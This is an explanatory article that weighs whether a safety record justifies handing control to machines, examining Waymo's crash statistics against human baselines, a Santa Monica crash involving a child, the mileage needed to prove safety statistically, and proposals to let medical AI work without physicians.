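# When a safety record justifies handing control to a machine, and whether the threshold transfers between fields

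## What is the argument from a safety record to handing over control?

A safety record is the number of harmful events per unit of operation, such as crashes per million miles or wrong doses per thousand prescriptions. Companies, regulators and doctors cite such records when they argue that a machine should do a dangerous task with no person in charge. Driverless cars are the best-known case. Waymo opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2018 and has since expanded to other American cities. Its cars crash less often per mile than human drivers do. Some writers conclude that resistance to the cars causes avoidable deaths. A few go further and conclude that medicine should also let software work with no person in charge.

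### The argument in driving and in medicine

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and executive at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, made the case for self-driving cars in *The New York Times* in late 2025. In the passage that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin compared Waymo's results to those of a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. He wrote of a "public health imperative" to expand the cars quickly. In an interview that New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried, Slotkin likened the daily deaths on American roads to the loss of a full plane, and said the country would have declared war on a disease that killed so many.

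By May 2026 the argument had reached state politics. In a letter described in Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), doctors urge states and cities to drop "unwarranted regulatory barriers" and cite efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. They also ask for stricter federal reporting of crash data. Schneier, a security technologist, thought the *Times* essay read as though Waymo had paid for it. Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, acknowledges that the figures come from Waymo but says peer-reviewed analyses reached similar conclusions.

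A clinical trial assigns patients to the treatment or the placebo at random, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Waymo, however, chooses where its cars drive. The rule about stopping a trial early therefore applies to driverless cars only after someone has adjusted the comparison with human drivers to be about as fair as random assignment would have made it.

Slotkin does not extend the record to AI doctors. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health-policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler do so most plainly. With the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs a virtual-care company, they argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing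 tests, prescribing treatment by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argued that once the machine alone is consistently better than the person alone, it is better than the two together, because the person's corrections add more errors than they remove. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler compared keeping a physician in the loop to refusing autonomous vehicles and letting people go on driving cars with automatic safety features. This version of the argument compares the machine with a person who already has its help, which is a higher standard than a person working unaided.

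Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also compares medical AI to driverless cars, but he stops well short of concluding that it should be given control. The Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026) summarizes a public talk in which Wachter said that people should judge medical AI, like driverless cars, against the present system rather than against perfection. In medicine, that system includes errors and long waits. Yet Wachter expects that seriously ill patients will still need doctors. Someone can accept his standard of comparison without agreeing that it settles who should be in charge, because a doctor's work includes things that error counts don't measure.

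### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The machine has a lower rate of harm than the people who now do the task. To check this, one has to ask how much safer driverless cars are, and how long a machine must run before a low count is more than luck.
2. The comparison is fair: machine and people face similar conditions, and someone counts their harms in the same way. In driving, the difficulty is which drivers to compare with. In medicine it is that doctors' errors often go uncounted.
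3. The rate will persist. New places, new software or the removal of a supervisor could change it. So could opponents who search for failures, or a machine that can tell when it is under test.
4. The harms are of equal weight. What a failure costs, and whether a death by machine counts the same as a death by human hand, both bear on this.
5. Someone answers for the failures. This is the question of who pays.

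Therefore, people should hand the task to the machine.

The medical analogy also assumes that the margin of safety people accepted in one field should suffice in another. Any general rule for handing over control depends on this assumption. The histories of aviation, rail and nuclear power offer evidence about it, because people in each field had to decide what to automate.

Everyday versions of the argument leave most of these premises unstated. In 2016 a writer for The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, described having reasoned that human drivers are dangerous and robotic cars are safe, so humans should get out of the driver's seat. The writer then noticed that this reasoning contained no data and tried to supply some. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had crashed 11 times in 1.7 million miles of exposure (the amount of operation that a record covers), or 6.5 times per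 million miles. For the human baseline, the rate of harm by people doing the same task, the writer used police-reported crashes, which came to 2.0 per million miles. On those numbers, the cars crashed 3.2 times as often per mile as human drivers.

But drivers leave many crashes unreported. If 30% of crashes are missing from police files, the ratio falls to 2.2, and if 55% are missing, it falls to 1.4. Only the baseline differs between the three calculations; the cars and their 11 crashes are the same. The numbers are long out of date, but such a ratio is still sensitive to how many crashes go unreported.

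Data on exposure can be missing too. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that federal rules require American operators to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but for most of its competitors the public has crash counts without mileage, which Slotkin calls "a numerator with no denominator". A safety record is also evidence only about the system that produced it. As The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* notes, a crash in a home-built plane is not evidence that a Boeing 737 is unsafe. By the same reasoning, Waymo's record is not evidence that a rival company's cars are safe.

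In medicine, the first premise faces an earlier problem with what the studies measure. Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that much of the evidence in the *JAMA* article concerns separate steps of care, often with simulated patients. The premise is about harm to patients, so better performance on those steps supports it only indirectly. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, for example, an AI assistant improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

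The fourth premise contains implicit judgments about severity and about machines. Slotkin recounts that when New York redesigned its intersections in 2014, total crashes and injuries rose in the first years while deaths fell. Anyone who calls those streets safer is judging that a death outweighs a number of lesser injuries, since by crash rate alone the streets would have looked more dangerous. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview published by Southwick (2026), Emanuel conceded that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Slotkin treats this as a double standard that kills people by delaying safer technology. People disagree about whether it is only a bias or partly a reasonable demand for someone to hold responsible, and this disagreement connects the fourth premise to the fifth. On the fifth, Emanuel acknowledges that rules for liability, regulatory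 approval and payment are not yet in place for autonomous AI in medicine.

### What counts as safe enough

A handover threshold is the level of demonstrated safety at which people give control of a task to a machine. People were asking where to set it before Waymo opened its public service. In 2017, Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, asked an audience whether they would accept a self-driving car as safe as a human driver, and then one twice as safe. Eran Rubens of Philips Healthcare applied the question to radiology in AuntMinnie's *Self-driving doctors?*, asking "How accurate is accurate enough?"

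A takeover request is a machine's signal for a person to resume control in the middle of a task. Cars at Level 3 of the industry's scale of driving automation make such requests when they meet a situation they cannot handle. The threshold governs whether the car may drive itself at all, while a takeover request arises on a particular road and leaves only seconds to respond. Waymo's cars have no driver, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. The requests came faster than the staff could answer, and cars stopped with their hazard lights on, blocking traffic. Slotkin reports that none crashed and nobody was hurt, so the episode does not appear in the crash record.

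Thresholds come in three kinds, and the most familiar compares the machine with people. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's. The January draft said "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A looser threshold of this kind is positive risk balance, which requires that a machine cause no more harm overall than the people it replaces. Those people include drunk and sleepy drivers, so a car could meet this threshold and still drive worse than a competent and careful person.

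An absolute threshold is a rate fixed in advance, regardless of how well people perform. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a new release of its system, one of which uses absolute thresholds. Waymo's engineers compare the predicted rates of improper stops and of strandings, in which someone has to fetch the car, with target rates that they do not publish. But they compare the predicted rate of collisions with a benchmark drawn from human driving.

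The third kind is a list of conditions that must all be met. The UN rules include such a list alongside their relative threshold. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, fit each car with a data recorder, and monitor and report performance after launch. A car without a recorder would fail even if its crash rate were excellent. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, stresses that the draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, and sets no single numerical threshold. Waymo's twelve criteria resemble a checklist, but the company weighs them together.

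A safety record is most directly relevant to a relative or an absolute threshold, but even there it comes late, because a car can't build a record of driving with no one in charge until someone allows it to drive that way. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo makes a prediction from simulation, closed courses and road tests, approves the release, and then checks the prediction against the record. The record is therefore better evidence for extending a handover than for making the first one. Medical AI is mostly still at the first handover. Emanuel acknowledges that few of the studies took place in real clinics, though Utah has begun a pilot in which software renews prescriptions, as the Utah Department of Commerce describes in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

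### Three ways to move a record

People usually cite a safety record for more than the system and setting that produced it. The smallest extension is to the same system under different operating conditions, meaning the mix of places, weather, users and situations in which it works. Daniel Chu, a former Waymo executive, gives an example in *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries* (2026), a talk to a workshop on AI in cancer care. Waymo began in Phoenix because the weather was steady, the roads formed a grid and there were fewer pedestrians. When it expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles, its cars met hills, fog and crowded intersections, which posed dangers they had rarely faced in Phoenix.

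A safety record may also be applied to a changed system doing the same task. Slotkin reports that in June 2026 Waymo issued a software recall for its entire fleet and took its cars off highways because some had driven into stretches closed for construction. The repair presumably made the cars safer, but the miles driven on the old software are evidence about the new software only to the extent that the two behave alike. Chu raises the same problem for cancer AI, asking which model updates should require fresh validation. Companies often change city and software together, and then the two sources of doubt add up.

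The largest step is to apply one system's safety record to a different system in a different field, where a field is a whole area of activity with its own harms, data and law. Chu's slides compare driving with cancer care, matching the endless odd cases on open roads with rare tumor subtypes, and sensor noise with flaws in medical images. Chu then offers five lessons said to "transfer directly", all about method, such as building a formal safety case and avoiding measures that mix the machine's performance with its supervisor's. None is a safety margin, and a cancer system that followed them would still have to collect its own evidence. Emanuel and Baker-Butler take the analogy further, using the case for driverless cars as a reason to take the physician out of the loop.

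That stronger use depends on how much harm people cause in a field and whether anyone has measured it. In driving, TechSpot reports the IIHS result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for people, a margin of 68%. The same margin in another field would leave 32% of the harm people cause there, which might be a great deal or very little, and nobody could calculate it without knowing the human baseline. For that reason, The Incidental Economist's writer drew the opposite lesson from the analogy. Medical procedures have far smaller denominators than driving and their errors are badly reported, so the writer expected that proving medical machines safe would be even harder than it had been for robotic cars.

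## How much safer than human drivers are driverless cars, and which drivers are they compared with?

In the American cities where Waymo operates, its driverless cars have about two-thirds fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers, and about four-fifths fewer crashes that injure someone. The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The difference would be smaller if the cars were compared only with careful drivers, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

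### Building the comparison

A crash comparison needs counts of crashes and miles for both the machine and human drivers. Making those counts comparable takes a lot of work, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) shows most of it. The study, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless crashes with those of human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024.

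Researchers comparing driverless cars with human drivers first had to decide which crashes to count. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators of automated cars to report their crashes, and until June 2025 its order covered almost any physical contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the collisions it has reported, each vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes enough damage ($1,000 in California and Texas).

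One way to handle uneven reporting is to count only outcomes that are usually recorded for both driverless cars and human drivers, such as injuries or airbag deployments, though this leaves far fewer crashes to compare. Tow-aways are a poor measure because operators send a truck for any automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even after a bump. In the federal reports on automated cars, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which a truck towed only the automated car and 159 in which it towed the other party's. Damage can't explain this difference, because the automated car is usually the stationary one that somebody else hits.

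Teoh and colleagues counted crashes that a person would report to police, a broad class, so they had to read the records to exclude trivial incidents. They started with 1,692 federal records, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not really crashes. Two more had no usable description, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known name. They accepted an answer if two of the three authors agreed, and discussed the rest. They counted the 80 crashes they marked yes and the 79 they marked maybe, together 22% of the total. Waymo accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of the 89 its car had no driver.

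The result depends heavily on this judgment. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymos. If the authors had compared all 372 with the crashes in human drivers' police reports, Waymo would have looked 83% worse than human drivers. If they had counted only the 25 they were sure about, it would have looked 88% better.

Police involvement can be used to partly check these judgments. Operators noted some police role in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not worth reporting, 42% of those they coded "maybe" and 68% of those they coded "yes". They take this rise as a sign that they coded consistently. But if the same shares hold for driverless Waymos, police had some role in about 82 of their crashes, not 64, and counting those would reduce Waymo's advantage from 68% to about 60%. An officer who attends does not always file a report, so 82 is probably too high a count of police-reported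 crashes.

Another weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang had a language model sort similar reports and checked its answers against the coded fields on the same forms. The model classed 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable, because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by also using the coded airbag field, but they relied on the descriptions to determine who hit whom. Jang's model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the points of contact showed that it was.

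The study used Waymo's published mileage, which gave about 50 million driverless miles for the period. It therefore depends on the company for the distance driven, though not for its judgments about the crashes. For human drivers, the study used federal estimates of 222 billion miles.

A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers. That rate is higher than the rate of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

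The human miles also have to come from similar roads. Teoh and colleagues took human crashes from the same urban areas and years and left out freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver. The match is still loose, since nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The San Francisco urban area also includes Oakland and other places that Waymo did not serve. Waymo's own analysts match locations more closely by dividing each city into small map cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by how much the company drives there, because people crash more often in dense districts.

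Comparisons must also account for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Waymo adjusts the human rate to correct for this. For injury crashes, it divides the rate by 0.68, the share that police hear of, which raises it by 47%. Teoh and colleagues leave the human count alone and discard the driverless cars' crashes that a person would not have reported. Using both methods in full would correct for underreporting twice. The size of Waymo's correction is also uncertain in any one city, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting rates vary by place.

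### What the IIHS study found

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

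Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is between 60% and 75%. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it comes from only two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo would have done about 48% better than human drivers there. Arizona's lower reporting threshold of $300 brings more minor human crashes into the Phoenix count, which probably makes Waymo look somewhat safer by comparison.

Adjusting for where Waymo drives makes little difference to the comparison across the four cities. Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, while people's miles were split more evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that.

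The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, though there were only two such crashes. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be chance. Crashes involving a single vehicle were 85% less common, and crashes with injuries were 81% less common. Crashes with cyclists were no less common, but there were only three. Nobody died in the Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

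### Why Waymo's own figures are higher

Waymo updates its safety figures every few months. The latest set, covered in September by Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), includes 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. It found 79% fewer injury crashes, a result Waymo cited in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) when it welcomed the IIHS findings.

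| Analysis | Miles (millions) | Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Crashes a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 | Injury | not given here | not given here | 79% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 | Injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
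| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different outcomes, and Waymo's advantage is larger for more serious crashes. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles showed the same pattern, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes but 80% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Jang. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few crashes, roughly 3 where average drivers would have had 58, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

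The three analyses find similar reductions in injury crashes relative to human drivers, of 79%, 81% and 82%, but they count crashes differently. Waymo's latest rates, for both its own cars and human drivers, are about two and a half times those in the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues. For its cars, Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out complaints of pain that nobody would have reported to the police. For human drivers, Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to dangerous districts. Because these choices raise both rates by about the same factor, the percentage reductions stay similar. Without the correction for under-reporting, Waymo's 82% would fall to about 74%.

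In the IIHS study, human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human baseline for the city is 6.71. Correcting for under-reporting would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because the IIHS figure averages over a whole urban region and Waymo's gives more weight to the crowded streets where robotaxis mostly drive. The difference in baselines largely explains why Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city while the IIHS figures give a 76% reduction. Waymo's baseline is the better match for where its cars drive, but the adjustment is so large that readers have to trust the company's model of the city as well as its crash reports.

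### What might inflate the margin

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang tried to measure the effect on severity, counting only crashes that involved an injury, towing or airbag deployment. Somebody was hurt in 14% of these crashes when the driverless car was empty, in 44% when it had passengers, and in 66% when a person was driving. Leaving out the empty cars removed about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

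That is a large share of the severity gap, which measures how bad crashes are once they happen. Empty seats do not affect the 68% reduction in crashes of any severity in the same way. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate to what Jang's figures suggest for occupied cars would lower the IIHS injury reduction from 81% to about 71%. Waymo makes the good point that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag deployments was 82%, about the same as for injuries. Jang also notes that trips with passengers may use different routes, times and speeds, so comparing only occupied cars is imperfect too.

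Empty cars also affect the denominator, because a mile that a robotaxi drives to its next customer counts as exposure but takes nobody anywhere. Waymo does not publish how many of its 50 million miles were empty. If half were, which is only a guess, it would have had 2.56 crashes per million miles with a passenger, 37% below the human rate. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between customers, but most private cars don't make such trips. Teoh and colleagues add that any extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit of having fewer people exposed to injury.

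Waymo's safety record might also be due to its cars rather than its software. Its vehicles are recent models, which crash less no matter who drives them. The reinsurer Swiss Re tested this explanation together with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Those percentages imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, a difference far too small to explain Waymo's lower claim rates.

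None of these comparisons is possible for companies that publish little or no mileage. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS test before it took its cars off the road in October 2023, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate because they had no comparable mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study of San Francisco, used some mileage from Californian regulators, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and reported a higher crash rate for Cruise.

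Jang's study compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, without using mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. The results cover every company that files federal reports, although Waymo supplied 79% of the driverless cases. They cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, because a fleet with few left-turn crashes might have many of some other kind.

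Remote staff answer requests from Waymo's cars, and some critics doubt that a car with such help is really driving itself. Waymo says that its staff advise the car but do not steer it, and that an outside auditor has approved the arrangement. The dispute matters little for the crash rate, since the crashes count against Waymo either way. But the record covers cars with staff available to help, so anyone who cites it in favor of a system without such staff is citing evidence about a different kind of system. Federal data make it hard to compare companies' use of remote staff, because one code covers both advising a car and driving it by remote control.

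### The average driver, the attentive driver and the careful driver

All the percentages so far compare driverless cars with the average human driver. That is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads, since passengers and other road users would otherwise face today's drivers. A positive risk balance also requires this baseline, and it is the only one with good data, because states count everybody's crashes and miles together. But Teoh and colleagues warn that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than people, since people could drive more safely than they do.

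A stricter baseline is a driver who is sober, awake and watching the road. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", and uses it when testing how well its software avoids collisions. Engineers can model how fast such a driver would react in a given situation and compare the car's reaction. Estimating a crash rate for these drivers is much harder, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, and the same person drifts in and out of it during a single trip. To match Waymo's rate in the IIHS study, sober, attentive drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver. Some groups may do so, but the data to check this do not exist.

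Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the British test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have. A careful driver has often slowed down before a danger appears, whereas a NIEON driver reacts quickly once it does. The British baseline is therefore partly a standard of conduct, and a low crash rate cannot fully show that a car has met it.

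### One crash, three verdicts

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph, past a line of five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

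The speed limit at that point was 25 mph. A 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, but the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone. The car had slowed to less than 6 mph before impact, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

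The car did well compared with the average driver. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, presumably including this one. Average drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

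The car also did better than an attentive driver would have, though by a smaller margin. Suppose that it braked hard for a dry road, at about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. A person also driving at 17 mph who braked just as hard, but a quarter of a second later, would have hit the girl at nearly 14 mph. Few human drivers could react as fast as a computer that constantly monitors the road. Waymo and its defenders made this argument after the crash, and the company said the incident demonstrated "the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of driverless cars, accepts that the claim is almost certainly true.

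Both verdicts take the speed of 17 mph as given. Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this. According to the essay, he thinks the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver, who would have seen children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars and slowed down before anyone ran out. A rough calculation suggests that driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, a car's squared speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces it by 253 (289 minus 36). A car at 15 mph has only 225 to lose, so if it had begun braking just as hard at the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. This assumes the reported impact speed is accurate and ignores how far she would have moved in the meantime.

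So the car may well have failed the careful-driver standard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, says the agency will examine whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians. The NTSB is also investigating and had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

*Better Than Whom?* discusses several problems with Koopman's standard. Courts decide after the event whether a human driver acted reasonably, but programmers have to specify reasonable behaviour in advance. If investigators work backwards from every injury, they can always find that more caution would have prevented it, and no car would ever pass. Companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets. The essay treats delay as the hardest objection to dismiss, because while a company works towards the higher standard, people who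 may be drunk or exhausted drive the miles that its cars could have driven. It replies that this reasoning would justify any car that is safer than the average driver, however it behaved around children, and that few people would accept such a car.

The hindsight objection seems weak in the Santa Monica case, as the essay also argues, because a school at drop-off time is an obvious place to slow down. The objection is much stronger on an ordinary street with nothing unusual in view. The essay therefore proposes firm rules for places whose dangers everyone can recognize beforehand, such as construction sites and school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car detected and how it responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every injury as proof of fault. Under a school-zone rule, an investigator could judge the Santa Monica car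 by its speed on the approach, without deciding how a hypothetical driver would have behaved.

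## How long must a machine run safely before its record counts as proof?

A machine may have killed no one because it is very safe or because it has not run for long. The more rarely people cause a harm, the longer a machine must run to show that it is at least as safe. On American roads, about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would therefore need to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, and billions of miles to show that it is slightly safer. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to prove that they are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not far enough to prove that they are in fewer fatal crashes.

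### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a car has a small, fixed chance r of killing someone in each mile, independent of what happens in other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which for tiny r is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. A car that kills once per 100 million miles on average therefore has a 37% chance of driving its first 100 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a car kills less often than that.

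Statisticians work backward from a clean record to the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced it. By convention, "plausibly" usually means with at least a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, or r = 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n miles with no events, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The rule applies to any kind of exposure. If software renews 3,000 prescriptions without an error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Confirming aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure.

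*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the calculation to driving. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would hold only if no one died along the way.

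The figure also depends on how sure people want to be. At 99% confidence it rises to about 420 million miles. At 50%, a level that carmakers sometimes use for individual components, it falls to about 64 million. 95% confidence means that a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

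Driving 275 million miles without a death shows that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is modestly better takes much longer, because the fleet will have deaths of its own and chance variation can easily hide the difference between two similar counts. If a fleet is truly 20% safer, it would average about 8.7 deaths over a billion miles, compared with about 10.9 for human drivers. That difference of 2.2 is smaller than the chance variation in the fleet's count, which is typically about 3 in either direction. With more miles, the difference grows in proportion to the distance while the chance variation grows only with its square root, so the difference eventually becomes detectable.

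For this fleet, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, so the public would have to accept the fleet's deaths before the record proved the cars safer.

Their formula simplifies to 567 million miles × (1 − A)/A², where A is the improvement as a fraction. Because A is squared, halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the distance required. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

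The formula fails for large improvements. For a fleet that is 80% safer, it gives 177 million miles, which is impossible because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The error comes from using the normal distribution, or bell curve, to approximate small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's estimate and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo for this error, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. An exact calculation for the fleet that is 80% safer gives about 580 million miles. A very large reduction in deaths could therefore be provable within a few years of large-scale operation, but a small one might never be.

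### The deaths in Waymo's record

In 2025, US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of 2.98 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2025 rate. Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, so its record would be convincing only if it had no deaths, and even then just barely.

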